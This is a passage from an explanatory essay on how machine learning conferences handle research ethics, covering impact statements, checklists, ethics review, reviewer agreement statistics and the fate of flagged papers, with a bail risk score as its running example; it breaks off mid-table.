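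Reviewers also can't enforce standards that their field hasn't agreed on. In 2015, researchers submitted a study of internet censorship to SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks. They had used thousands of people's browsers, without those people's knowledge or consent, to test which websites were accessible. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a note at the top about the ethical controversy.

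Prunkl and colleagues suggested remedies including public criteria, sample statements and prizes for good statements. They warned that authors would copy guidance that was too detailed and write poor statements if it was too thin.

### Why a checklist replaced the statement

In 2021, after one year, the NeurIPS program chairs replaced the compulsory section with a paper checklist, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. The chairs had concluded from authors' feedback that authors wanted both more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. They built the new checklist on the conference's 2019 reproducibility checklist.

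The new form, NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), covered much more than ethics. One question was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Others were about the limits of the work and the assumptions behind any theorems. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable, and could add a short reason. The chairs preferred "yes" but said "no" was acceptable in some cases and was not grounds for rejection. They also told reviewers to reward authors who were open about possible harm, which in principle reduced the incentive to keep quiet.

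Authors state on the form whether they discussed possible harms, so "no" can be an honest answer. The inventor of the training algorithm could say "no" and add that she knows of no specific harm, without elaborating.

A change to the page limit may have mattered as much as the questions. In 2020 the impact section did not count towards the eight-page limit. From 2021 the limit was nine pages, but any discussion of harm had to fit within it. The chairs encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impact, but authors could use it for anything, so a longer discussion of harm now left less room for experiments.

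NeurIPS also published the standards that ethics reviewers would apply. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) acknowledged that there had been no public guidelines until then. In 2020, NeurIPS had given guidelines to its ethics reviewers but not to authors, so it assessed authors by criteria they could not read. A committee that included AI ethics researchers, legal scholars and machine learning researchers drafted the new version, starting from those private guidelines. The committee cited the analysis by Prunkl and colleagues as one of the requests for more structure and transparency.

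### The Code of Ethics

NeurIPS adopted a Code of Ethics in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee behind it, called it an initial version in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*.

The code is strictest about how authors conduct their research. They "must" pay participants fairly, and they "are required" to follow their institution's procedures for research on people. If there are none, they can arrange an equivalent informal review, for example by their peers. They should not use a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise it. Any data or models they release should come with a licence that states the intended use.

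According to NeurIPS, researchers who build a dataset about real people should ask for those people's explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". The group with ten years of court records could hardly track down every defendant, so for a dataset like this one, a sentence explaining the lack of consent would be enough.

For downstream impact, authors mostly have to consider and communicate. There are only two outright prohibitions:

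- NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. This is a test of purpose, so a better method for tracking moving objects could pass even if it later guided missiles.
- NeurIPS prohibits the circulation of research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Laws differ between countries, and some are unjust. The code allows for this by asking authors for additional information if they could not comply with a law because it violated human rights, such as freedom of expression.

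Two other passages come close to a ban. NeurIPS says researchers should not use surveillance to predict protected characteristics; the 2026 version names gender, race and sexuality. It also "strongly" discourages work that could be used to deny people rights such as privacy, health or liberty. A bail score helps a court decide who loses their liberty, so the developer's work seems to fall under this. But a score could also persuade judges to release people they would otherwise have jailed. NeurIPS also doesn't explain whether strongly discouraged work counts as a violation.

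### A flagged paper at NeurIPS in 2026

If the developer of the bail score had submitted a paper about it to NeurIPS in 2026, the checklist would have had to go at the end of the file. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist before any reviewer reads them. It also expects authors to consider possible harms, but they can discuss these anywhere in the paper and do not need a section on broader impacts.

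A reviewer notices that the data count arrests and worries that the model will exaggerate the risk from people in heavily policed districts. She flags the paper for ethics review. The ethics reviewers are volunteers who each read up to five papers, mostly in two weeks of July (NeurIPS, 2026). They might recommend that the developer report error rates for each district and warn courts against using the score alone.

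Authors can see these comments and reply to them, but can't upload a revised paper until after acceptance, so the reviewers are partly judging changes that authors have only promised to make. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if it accepts one, the authors can choose whether to publish the ethics review.

The ordinary reviewers and the area chair then take the comments from the ethics review into account. NeurIPS describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process" for acceptance and says that ethics review is not punitive. The program committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the code, but rarely does. When it has, the authors received guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

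That system is mild and gives the developer good reasons to cooperate. The outcome also depends heavily on the first step, because if none of the ordinary reviewers had thought about policing, the paper would probably never have reached anyone chosen for their knowledge of ethics.

### ICML's standard sentences

ICML still requires a separate impact statement at the end of every paper, which NeurIPS no longer does. The statement doesn't count towards the page limit. ICML also provides a standard version that authors may copy word for word if the consequences of their work are those already well established for progress in machine learning. Authors who use it write that their paper aims to advance machine learning and could affect society in many ways, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

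ICML supplies authors with boilerplate, which Hecht and colleagues only tolerated as a side effect. This has some merit, because the inventor of the algorithm may really have nothing specific to report, and the standard wording saves her from inventing something that reviewers would then have to read. The drawback is that authors decide for themselves whether the wording fits, so the developer of a bail score can paste it in as easily as the inventor can. ICML's only deterrent is a reminder that the statement will be visible if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

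ICML's *Research Ethics* is clearer than most rules about which risks authors must address. They must make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application. A paper on a hiring algorithm, for example, should acknowledge the risk of discrimination and ideally analyse it. But authors need not deal comprehensively with risks that arise when others apply a general-purpose method in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". That would excuse the inventor of such a method from the kind of discussion that Hecht and colleagues wanted from people who design graphics processors.

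ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies, and lists the systems that the Act bans. One entry covers using someone's personality traits and characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. The Act's own wording is narrower than this entry, which could lead an author to conclude that every risk score is illegal in Europe. The Act bans predictions based *solely* on profiling or personality. A score that draws on a defendant's criminal record, and that a judge weighs along with other evidence, may well be allowed.

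### ICLR, ACL and TMLR

At ICLR, authors must read and follow the conference's Code of Ethics and confirm this when they submit. For the 2027 conference, whose deadline was in September 2026, ICLR recommends but does not require an ethics statement of up to a page for papers that raise ethical questions, so authors can leave out whom their research might hurt. It does require a section on how they used AI tools. If a language model puts a substantial falsehood into a paper, ICLR treats it as the authors' own violation of the code.

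ICLR asks more of researchers in its code of ethics than in its forms. Under the code, researchers should give priority to the less advantaged when the interests of different groups conflict. They should also tell anyone who may deploy a system about its limitations and potential problems, which would include the inventor warning the court. ICLR may reject work that violates the code at any point, though it also describes the code as principles that "should not be seen as prescriptive". It planned to review the code every year at first, but the published version gives August 2020 as the last review.

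ACL's conferences take their papers from a shared reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review, which uses a long checklist largely based on the one NeurIPS introduced in 2021. Authors must justify every "no". They may admit to gaps, but they face rejection without review if they systematically leave out these justifications or don't show where in the paper to find the information. They must also discuss effects on society even if an ethics board has approved the work, which is a useful requirement because a board can miss problems.

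The guidance also separates three ways a technology can do harm: when it works as intended, when people use it as intended but it gives wrong results, and when someone misuses it. Authors who think only about misuse would miss the first two. With the bail score, a man who would have done no harm if released might spend months in jail, either because the score correctly rated his risk as high or because it overrated his risk. A landlord might misuse the scores by getting hold of them to screen tenants.

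*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with no annual deadline, expects authors to discuss possible harms where applicable, such as "any kind of criminal profiling", and ways to reduce them. It asks reviewers to consider the depth of this discussion but tells authors to avoid excessive speculation, and authors may find it hard to write in depth without speculating too much. Its most practical advice is that authors whose application is incidental to their method should replace a harmful example with a harmless one, such as classifying birds instead of people's ethnicity, and still mention the possible misuse.

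| | What authors must provide | Who reads it | Possible rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist; discussion of harm can go anywhere in the paper | Reviewers and area chair; ethics reviewers after a flag | For a missing checklist; by program chairs on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
| ICML | Impact statement, which can be the standard wording | Reviewers and area chair; ethics reviewers after a flag | By program chairs on ethical grounds in extreme cases |
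| ICLR | Confirmation that they follow the code; ethics statement optional | Reviewers, who can report possible violations | For violating the code, at any point |
| ACL | Checklist with reasons for each "no"; discussion of impacts and limitations | Reviewers | For systematically incomplete answers |
| TMLR | Discussion of harms and remedies, where applicable | Reviewers | For violating key ethical principles, in rare cases |

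The rules are similar because organisers borrow them. ICML and TMLR adapted theirs from NeurIPS. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine learning conference, is based on ICLR's code, which in turn drew on the ACM's. The copies share a problem that Prunkl and colleagues pointed out, which is that authors fill in the forms when the research is finished. NeurIPS tried to reduce this problem in 2021 by putting the checklist in its paper template. ACL Rolling Review advises authors to look at its questions early, while the answers can still affect their work.

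## What counts as an adequate discussion of ethics in a paper?

Asking authors about harm early is of little use if nobody knows what a good answer looks like, and conferences leave much of that to reviewers. In 2026, ICML's reviewers had to answer a question about how authors had dealt with the societal impact of their work. They could enter "yes" or suggest improvements, according to the review form reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026). Two reviewers could easily disagree about the same paragraph, because researchers apply at least four standards:

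- Any mention. The authors discuss possible harm somewhere in the paper.
- Specific harm. They explain who could get hurt, and how.
- Evidence. They support their claims with measurements or earlier research.
- Change. They did something to reduce the harm.

The developer of the bail score would meet the first standard by writing that the model may be biased, and the second by explaining that police patrol some districts more heavily, which makes people there look riskier. To meet the third, the developer would have to give error rates for each district. To meet the fourth, the developer would have to change the model or restrict its use.

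The right standard depends on what the discussion is for. Nanayakkara and colleagues considered three possible purposes: to make researchers reflect, to change what they work on next, and to keep them from being negligent or reckless. An author can reflect deeply and still write a poor paragraph, so the first purpose may not require a good statement, although a county official deciding whether to buy the score does need one.

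### Any mention

In 2020, when NeurIPS first required a statement, nearly every paper met the lowest standard. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their mean length was 169 words and the median was 138. The shortest were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis.

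Ashurst and colleagues counted 185 papers (10%) as opting out. The rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but 2% in applications. These figures involve some judgment, because the team assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt, then sorted 361 shorter ones by hand and found 74 of them ambiguous. Some authors implied that the requirement did not apply to them but then named a real-world use.

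This is a big change from the influential 2008–2019 papers that Birhane and her team read, of which only 2% mentioned harm. But authors still preferred to write about benefits. The average statement used synonyms for "positive" 4.6 times and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure, partly because an author can praise a method by mentioning hospitals without using any positive word.

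A year later NeurIPS only encouraged authors to discuss harm. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) reports that 768 of the papers at that conference (33%) contained such a discussion. The median discussion in the main text was short, at 113 words, probably in part because of the new page limit.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined two music technology conferences with different rules. In 2024, ISMIR, which covers computer analysis of music, let authors add an extra page on ethics, and 37 of 133 papers included one. Six of these pages said only that an ethics board had approved the project, two others discussed no consequences, and the remaining 29 (22% of all 133 papers) described possible harms. NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires an ethics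 statement, and 49 of its 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Most were a single paragraph that closely followed the conference's instructions.

Barnett and colleagues think these NIME statements achieve little. But NIME had asked about research ethics, including funding, conflicts of interest and participants' consent, and authors answered the question. If conference organizers want authors to discuss musicians losing work, they should ask about it.

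In a larger comparison from computer security, *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 1,154 papers from the field's four leading conferences in 2024. None of the conferences yet required authors to discuss ethics, and 839 of the papers (73%) did not. Papers based on studies of people were much more likely to include a discussion: 102 of 116 did (88%), compared with 213 of the other 1,038 (21%). Many of those other papers contained proofs or system designs, but a tool that finds flaws in software can help attackers even if the research did not involve human subjects.

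One of the four conferences, USENIX Security, made an ethics section compulsory in 2025. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that it rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section. The researchers interviewed 20 security researchers, and more than half said that ethics sections help them reflect. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX than for any other conference. But two junior researchers described copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section, and a former program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it".

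| Papers | Rule at the time | Share with a discussion of ethics or impact |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | Required, but authors could write "not applicable" | 90% |
| NeurIPS 2021 | Encouraged | 33% |
| ISMIR 2024 | Optional extra page | 28% (22% described harms) |
| NIME 2024 and 2025, AI-related | Required | 98%, mostly on funding and consent |
| Four security conferences, 2024 | Recommended where relevant | 27% |

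The studies define a discussion of ethics differently, so small gaps between these rows mean little, but the gap between required and voluntary statements is far too large for definitions to explain. Counting statements is pointless once a conference requires them, so Hantke and colleagues, who tracked how many security papers mentioned ethics from 2000 onwards, stopped at 2024. Until then, authors mostly wrote about ethics voluntarily.

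The best argument for accepting any mention of ethics is that a rule requiring one in every paper reaches authors who would never have volunteered it. One interviewee thought that the papers with the most serious ethical problems come from authors who do not realise that ethics applies to them. Even a bad paragraph from such an author gives a reviewer something to question.

### Who could get hurt, and how

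Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements from 2020 and found that the most common theme was efficiency (30%), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 10% of the statements covered the environment, and about 6% covered jobs. Some authors treated efficiency as a social benefit in itself, without explaining who would gain from it.

The best statements were quite specific. A paper on genetic risk scores explained that most of the studies behind such scores used people of European ancestry. The scores are therefore more accurate for those people and could widen gaps in health. Another paper worked through a case study of parole decisions, which are similar to bail decisions. At the other extreme, a paper on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, described the benefits of its method and then added that any such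 method, including its own, could have military uses.

A simple test is to imagine the sentence in someone else's paper. The sentence about genetic scores would make no sense in a paper on speech recognition, but the one about military uses would be true of any paper on reinforcement learning.

The overall numbers make many statements look more specific than they are. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that 64% referred to somebody the work might affect, but that count included authors who named only a field, such as healthcare. It was also not always clear whether authors used "bias" to mean discrimination or, as statisticians do, any systematic error. One team warned that failures in its software for cleaning up images might cause "biases" in other systems, which could mean visual errors such as blurry edges or discrimination that leads to wrongful arrests.

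Authors also tend to pick harms that put the blame on someone else. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 231 statements they sampled from 2021 mentioned malicious users, who would typically make fake videos, spread fake news or spy on people. They suggest that authors should also consider harm from well-meaning users, as ACL's guidance does.

The music papers suggest that employers may influence the choice too. Of the 29 ISMIR statements that described harms, 13 mentioned copyright infringement. Barnett and colleagues also looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Only two of the 25 mentioned copyright infringement. They suspect that companies are wary of raising the subject. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and they chose part of it themselves, but a company facing copyright lawsuits would have an obvious reason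 not to mention it.

A harm can be real even if it is common to the whole field. Liu and colleagues have a sensible rule that authors should say whether a problem is specific to their paper or common to the field, and begin with the specific ones.

### Evidence for the claims

A specific prediction may still be a guess. A few authors in 2021 wrote that their work would do more good than harm, but Liu and colleagues complain that these authors did not weigh the good against the harm or offer any evidence.

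Some evidence is easy to provide. Barnett and colleagues point out that anyone who trains a model can estimate its energy use by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws and by the hours of training. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) could have included such an estimate in one sentence. Li, Liang and Raj used AI agents at Meta to improve a system that ranks search suggestions. On the NeurIPS checklist, they answered "No" when asked whether they had discussed both good and bad effects on society, and they listed the risks they had left out, including greater use of computing power and uneven effects on different users.

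That answer is unusually honest, but the team also reported that the project took about 360,000 hours of chip time. If each chip drew 500 watts, the project used 180,000 kilowatt-hours, roughly what 17 American homes use in a year. Readers could then judge whether that was a lot of energy for a 0.23% increase in searches. Evidence about uneven effects would have taken more work, because the team would have had to compare results for different groups of users.

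Authors who can't measure a harm themselves could rely on people who study it. In 2024 Jessica Hullman, in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, proposed that authors discuss impacts as part of related work, where they compare their paper with earlier research, and cite critical scholarship there. Hullman had helped analyse the NeurIPS statements from 2020 and 2021, and found many of them "fairly vacuous".

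She gave four reasons. Critics of a technology have less incentive than its inventors to play down its harm. Authors know what to expect if they fail to cite relevant work, but they don't know how reviewers judge an impact statement. It seems contradictory to say that social consequences take careful thought and then expect people who have never considered them to describe them well. Finally, researchers often write the related work section early, when they might still change the project.

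A commenter on Hullman's post predicted that this would only produce boilerplate with citations. Authors would grab any critical paper on the night of the deadline, everyone would copy the same few references whatever their quality, and critics would rush to publish the standard objection to each new method. She replied that she did not see much value in the statements as they were, but that if conferences insisted on them, there was a better way to do it.

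The commenter is probably right about the copying, but citations are still more useful than a vague sentence about fairness because a reviewer can look them up and see whether they relate to the paper. Hullman's proposal works best for problems that many papers share. The developer of the bail score should certainly read what criminologists have written about arrest records, but no criminologist has measured how often this particular model is wrong in each district, which the developer can do. An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS asked for a similar measurement in 2021, saying that a paper on images of faces should report how well its method worked for different kinds of people.

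### Does naming a harm lead anyone to reduce it?

In 2021, NeurIPS asked authors to discuss ways of reducing any harm they identified. Liu and colleagues found that 26 of the 231 statements (11%) proposed one, and that in five (2.2%) the authors had carried one out. One of those five teams was concerned about the energy it takes to train large networks and offered a faster approximation, which the paper would presumably have promoted anyway. Another team warned that its algorithm might help people to identify minorities and discriminate against them, and wrote that "it should be ensured" that nobody could use the method for harm, but did not explain who should ensure this or how.

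Authors often passed responsibility to one of three groups. Some told practitioners to apply the method with care. Others pointed to their subfield. One team wrote that all methods for sorting data into clusters have problems with fairness and privacy, and that its own method therefore added no new ones. Others left the matter to future research.

Practitioners know where the system will run, but a warning to "take care" leaves out what they should check. The developer of the bail score could tell a court to compare the scores with actual rearrests in each district every six months, and to stop using the scores if the gap grows. The argument from the subfield is subject to the problem of many hands, since every author in the field can make it.

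Ethics reviewers did not demand much more. Liu and colleagues read the 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. In 51% of them, the reviewer asked authors to identify or discuss a problem, and in 27% to do something towards reducing it. Reviewers asked for additions to the paper in 67% of the reviews and for removals in 6%. One wrote that authors did not have to "fix" the problems but should explain how these affected their view of the model's value. (Reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are not public, and reviewers may have been tougher on those.)

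The reviewers also disagreed about whether a paper can be excused for a problem common to its subfield. One excused a team's use of two questionable image datasets because the datasets were well established and, in the reviewer's view, a single set of authors should not have to decide whether they should be used. Another was unimpressed by a team that admitted its model needed a great deal of data but said, in effect, that every other model did too.

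In the 2026 version of *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito asked more directly whether authors who name a danger also reduce it. They audited 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems to test their security, a field where misuse is easy to imagine. Authors acknowledged the risk of misuse in 57% of the papers but reported a concrete measure against it in only 15%. The measures that counted were restricting access to the code for security reasons, reporting flaws to the companies that could fix them, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

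By contrast, 91% of the papers described precautions against accidents during the experiment, such as running the agent in a sealed-off environment. Their authors took research ethics seriously but did much less to address downstream impact.

Happe and Cito define a concrete measure strictly, and some authors may have kept their code private to prevent misuse without saying so. In a looser count, Happe and Cito gave all of these authors the benefit of the doubt, included general security advice, and treated every team that took precautions in the laboratory as aware of the danger. By that count, 96% of papers showed awareness and 70% had some countermeasure, which is a smaller gap than under the strict definition.

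Of the papers that acknowledged misuse, 52% offered defenders at least general advice, compared with 9% of the others. For concrete measures, the figures were 23% and 4%, respectively, but with so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. These numbers don't show whether writing about misuse led authors to act or whether conscientious authors did both.

Most of the 54 papers predate the stricter rules that security conferences adopted for 2026. Happe and Cito doubt those rules will close the gap, since authors can satisfy most of them by describing who might get hurt. They would rather have conferences ask what steps prevent the harm and what harm remains.

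But a conference can't sensibly require every project to change. Some projects don't need to, and some harms are beyond the authors' control. Authors who had to show a change would soon invent small ones. A search for changes would also miss researchers who dropped a project, because they left no paper to audit. USENIX Security has a reasonable compromise. Authors must list what they did to reduce the risks or, if they did nothing, the risks that remain. Under that rule, the developer could leave the model as it is but would have to tell the court so.

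### When is "not applicable" good enough?

Someone who has proved a theorem may have no harms to list or reduce, but three quarters of the theory papers at NeurIPS 2020 still included some kind of statement.

That burdens readers as well as authors. At 169 words each, the 1,898 statements come to about 320,000 words, as long as three or four novels. The more speculation theorists add, the harder it is to find the sentence about genetic scores. NeurIPS still accepts this reasoning. Under its current guidelines, authors need not point out that a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks could help people train fake-video models faster. This exemption clearly covers the inventor of the training algorithm behind the bail score.

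Authors decide for themselves whether they qualify, which is also a problem with ICML's standard wording. In 2020 NeurIPS excused both theory and work that was "general enough" to have no particular application in view, which describes many powerful methods. Theory and optimisation account for only about 80 of the 185 opt-outs, going by the rates that Ashurst and colleagues report. Some of the others were surely theoretical too, since a paper on algorithms can consist entirely of proofs, but readers can't tell which from a bare "not applicable".

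Authors can also deny harm out of habit. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which describes an AI system to help with peer review, reports finding no negative effects on society in one checklist answer but names two in the next: researchers might game the system by farming citations, and people might rely too heavily on automated scores.

Several of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought that a paper with no ethical issues should need only a brief note explaining why there are none. One senior researcher feared that strict rules would backfire, as complicated password rules did when people responded by reusing weak passwords.

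When a paper gives a reason for its ethical claims, others can check it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* states that the work complied with the NeurIPS code partly because it used only standard public image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ethics reviewers in 2021 had raised concerns about CIFAR-10, whose images came from a larger collection that MIT later withdrew because it contained offensive labels. This may not matter for a paper on learning theory, but a reader who thinks it does can see the stated reason and object.

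The inventor of a learning algorithm might write, "We prove a bound on training error and test the method on standard tables of numbers. We know of no use that raises risks beyond those of better prediction in general." Other people will copy these sentences. But if she had tested her method on court records, the first sentence would be false, and any reviewer who had read her experiments would notice.

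### Two statements about the bail score

The developer has much more to explain. Here is an invented statement that would meet the lowest standard:

> Our model could help courts make faster and fairer decisions. As with any machine learning method, biased data may lead to biased predictions, and malicious actors could misuse the technology. Practitioners should take care when they apply the model in real-world settings. We leave a fuller study of its societal impact to future work.

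And here is a better one:

> The model predicts arrest rather than crime. In our data, one in five rearrests ended without a charge, so people from heavily policed areas may get scores that are too high. The model labels 60 of every 1,000 defendants "high risk" even though police never rearrested them. The label is right three times in four in one district and half the time in the other. We chose this cut-off for accuracy, which treats a needless detention and a missed rearrest as equally bad. Courts may disagree, so we also report results for a lower cut-off. We dropped a feature that turned scores into recommendations to detain. We have not tested how judges react to the scores or how the model performs in other counties, and no court should use it for bail until someone has.

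Length doesn't explain the difference, since the second statement is slightly shorter than the median statement of 2020. Every sentence in the first statement would fit a paper on hiring or credit if the author replaced the word "courts". The first statement also mentions bias without identifying whom it is against, and it leaves the work to practitioners and future researchers without any guidance for either.

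A defence lawyer could learn from the second statement that her client's label is no more accurate than a coin toss in his district. A reviewer could recalculate the figures, and a county official could ask whether anyone has run the missing tests. The developer also dropped a feature from the product, but this is a modest change, and a judge may still treat a high score as a recommendation.

The second statement also has a gap. It assumes that courts should score defendants, and it doesn't address critics who reject the whole practice. It also took more work, because somebody had to trace the arrests that ended without a charge and calculate the results for each district. Its last sentence advises customers not to buy the product yet, and a company that hopes to sell the score by the spring would probably ask the developer to delete that sentence.

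## Does ethics review change the research?

A conference could make the developer keep that sentence as a condition of publication, or it could reject the paper. NeurIPS has imposed conditions and rejected papers on ethical grounds, but not often.

### What happened to flagged papers

In 2020, the first year of ethics review, NeurIPS sent 13 papers to its ethics reviewers. Prunkl and colleagues report that it rejected four and accepted seven on conditions. The program chairs, quoted in Computational Complexity (2021), said the conditions required some authors to rewrite their broader impact section to discuss the risks more clearly, and others to change the submission itself, for example by removing a problematic dataset.

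Rewriting the impact section changes what readers know about the work without changing the research, but an author who gives up a dataset has to repeat experiments and may get worse results.

In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics review, even those likely to fail on technical grounds, because it wanted the reviews to educate authors. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions (2.9%). The chairs accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, which the authors all met. They rejected another paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

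Ethics formally decided the outcome, or put conditions on it, for about one submission in a thousand. But flagged papers did worse than submissions overall. NeurIPS accepted 16% of them, compared with 25.6% overall, and authors withdrew 29%, compared with 20%. At the overall acceptance rate, about 68 flagged papers would have been accepted, rather than about 42. Flags may have tipped some borderline decisions, but some reviewers flagged papers simply because the results were badly presented, and those papers would probably have failed anyway.

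Other conferences have had similar results. In 2021 NAACL, the North American branch of ACL, accepted seven papers subject to ethical conditions and later rejected one of them, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Most of the authors had to explain how they had handled research on people, or whether their data collection had complied with websites' terms of service. FAccT (2025), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, flagged 45 of 812 submissions, most often because a study of people did not mention approval from an ethics committee. Authors cleared up some of these cases in their replies. If the approval already existed, the flag improved the paper without changing the research.

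These counts leave out research that people dropped because they expected reviewers to object. This deterrence may be the most important effect of ethics review, but it is also the hardest to measure. A former program chair told Hantke and colleagues that if conferences never rejected anyone for unethical behaviour, people inclined to it would have no reason to stop. A senior researcher in the same study said that some questionable security experiments of 15 years ago would be impossible today, but security researchers' views on ethics also changed over those years for other reasons, including public rows over particular papers.

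### Would another committee have flagged the same papers?

Reviewers can deter bad research only if authors expect them to notice it. NeurIPS could check this with the papers that it gave to two committees in 2021. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of them, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report. Bengio and colleagues compared the ethics flags on 882 of them:

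| | Second committee flagged | Second committee did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee flagged | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| First committee did not flag | 19 | 840 | 859 |
| Total | 22 | 860 | 882 |

If the committees had flagged papers at random, they would have had about 0.6 flagged papers in common (23 × 22 / 882). They both flagged three, about five times as many, and chance alone would produce three or more only about one time in fifty. So the committees were responding to something in the papers. But when the first committee flagged a paper, the second also flagged it only 13% of the time. The equivalent figure for acceptance was about 50%.

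Reviewers on the same committee seldom agreed either. Only eight of the 9,122 submissions got a flag from more than one reviewer.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many problems reviewers missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting how many fish in the next catch are marked. If every flag was right and every problem was equally easy to notice, the same method gives 23 × 22 / 3 = 169 papers with ethical problems among the 882. That is almost certainly too high, because many flags were mistaken. If a third of the flags were mistaken, and none of those fell on a paper that both committees flagged, each committee flagged about 15 papers correctly. The estimate is then 15 × 15 / 3 = 75 papers, of which each committee noticed a fifth. Both estimates are weak because they depend on the three papers that both committees flagged,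 but they suggest that reviewers missed most of the problems.

Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators, as well as papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. A computer can search for the names of withdrawn datasets on the day of the deadline, without help from reviewers. A security researcher interviewed by Hantke and colleagues suggested that ethics committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers, which would give a much better estimate of how many problems reviewers miss.

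Mistaken flags waste ethics reviewers' time. In 2022 technical reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main part of NeurIPS (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, 2022). For 115 of these they ticked no category of concern, so the organisers had to read the papers to identify the problem. They found no apparent problem in 103. Technical reviewers did not have to explain their flags, and the simplest remedy Luccioni and colleagues mention is to require a written reason.

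Flags were more useful in the conference's datasets and benchmarks track. Reviewers flagged 81 papers there, and the organisers confirmed ethical issues in 31. They judged 25 of these serious and another four severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. A dataset often includes data about identifiable people who never agreed to be in it, so reviewers don't have to speculate about how the work might be used later.

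### How often ethics reviewers agree

People chosen for their knowledge of ethics agreed with each other more often. In 2021, 202 flagged papers received two ethics reviews each. For about 35% of the papers, both reviewers ticked a box to say that there was no ethical issue. For 39%, neither did, and for the other 26%, only one did.

If we assume that an unticked box means the reviewer saw an issue, the two agreed about 74% of the papers. That sounds good, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

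κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Both ethics reviewers ticked "no issue" on 35% of the papers and they split on another 26%, so on average a reviewer ticked it on 48%. Two people who each ticked "no issue" on a random 48% of the papers would agree 0.48² + 0.52² of the time, or about 50%. The ethics reviewers agreed on 74.4% of the papers, so kappa is (0.744 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501), or about 0.49, which is roughly half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

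The assumption matters because some reviewers may have left the box empty by mistake. The same calculation for the two committees' flags gives a kappa of only 0.11, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the committees were looking for a few problems among hundreds of papers, while the ethics reviewers saw only papers that somebody had already flagged.

Ethics reviewers found it harder to agree on whether authors had dealt with an issue. For 82% of the papers, at least one reviewer said the authors had not acknowledged the issue, and in 43% of those cases the other said they had acknowledged it adequately. The reviewers therefore split on 35% of the papers, which gives a kappa of about 0.23 if the remaining pairs agreed. For example, one ethics reviewer might accept a paragraph about arrests from the developer of the bail score, while the other might want a different dataset.

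Disagreement like this does little damage when the reviews are advice, since the developer can learn from both. It would be much more worrying if one reviewer's opinion could get a paper rejected. Some of the disagreement presumably comes from different values rather than carelessness, so better instructions will not remove all of it.

### What authors change after a rejection

What authors do once reviewers have no more say is a better test of ethics review than what they promise, since they will promise a lot to get a paper accepted. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, checked this at ICLR, which publishes submissions and reviews even for rejected papers.

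The team collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 submissions with ethics flags. The annual number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, while the conference was growing fast. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The team then searched a large index of publications for later versions. Because authors often change the title, abstract or list of co-authors, the team ranked possible matches by computer, read the best 601 pairs themselves, and kept the 446 that were clearly the same project.

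For each pair, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. "Procedures" included consent, oversight and who could access the data. "Methods" covered the data, models, tests and experimental design.

| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
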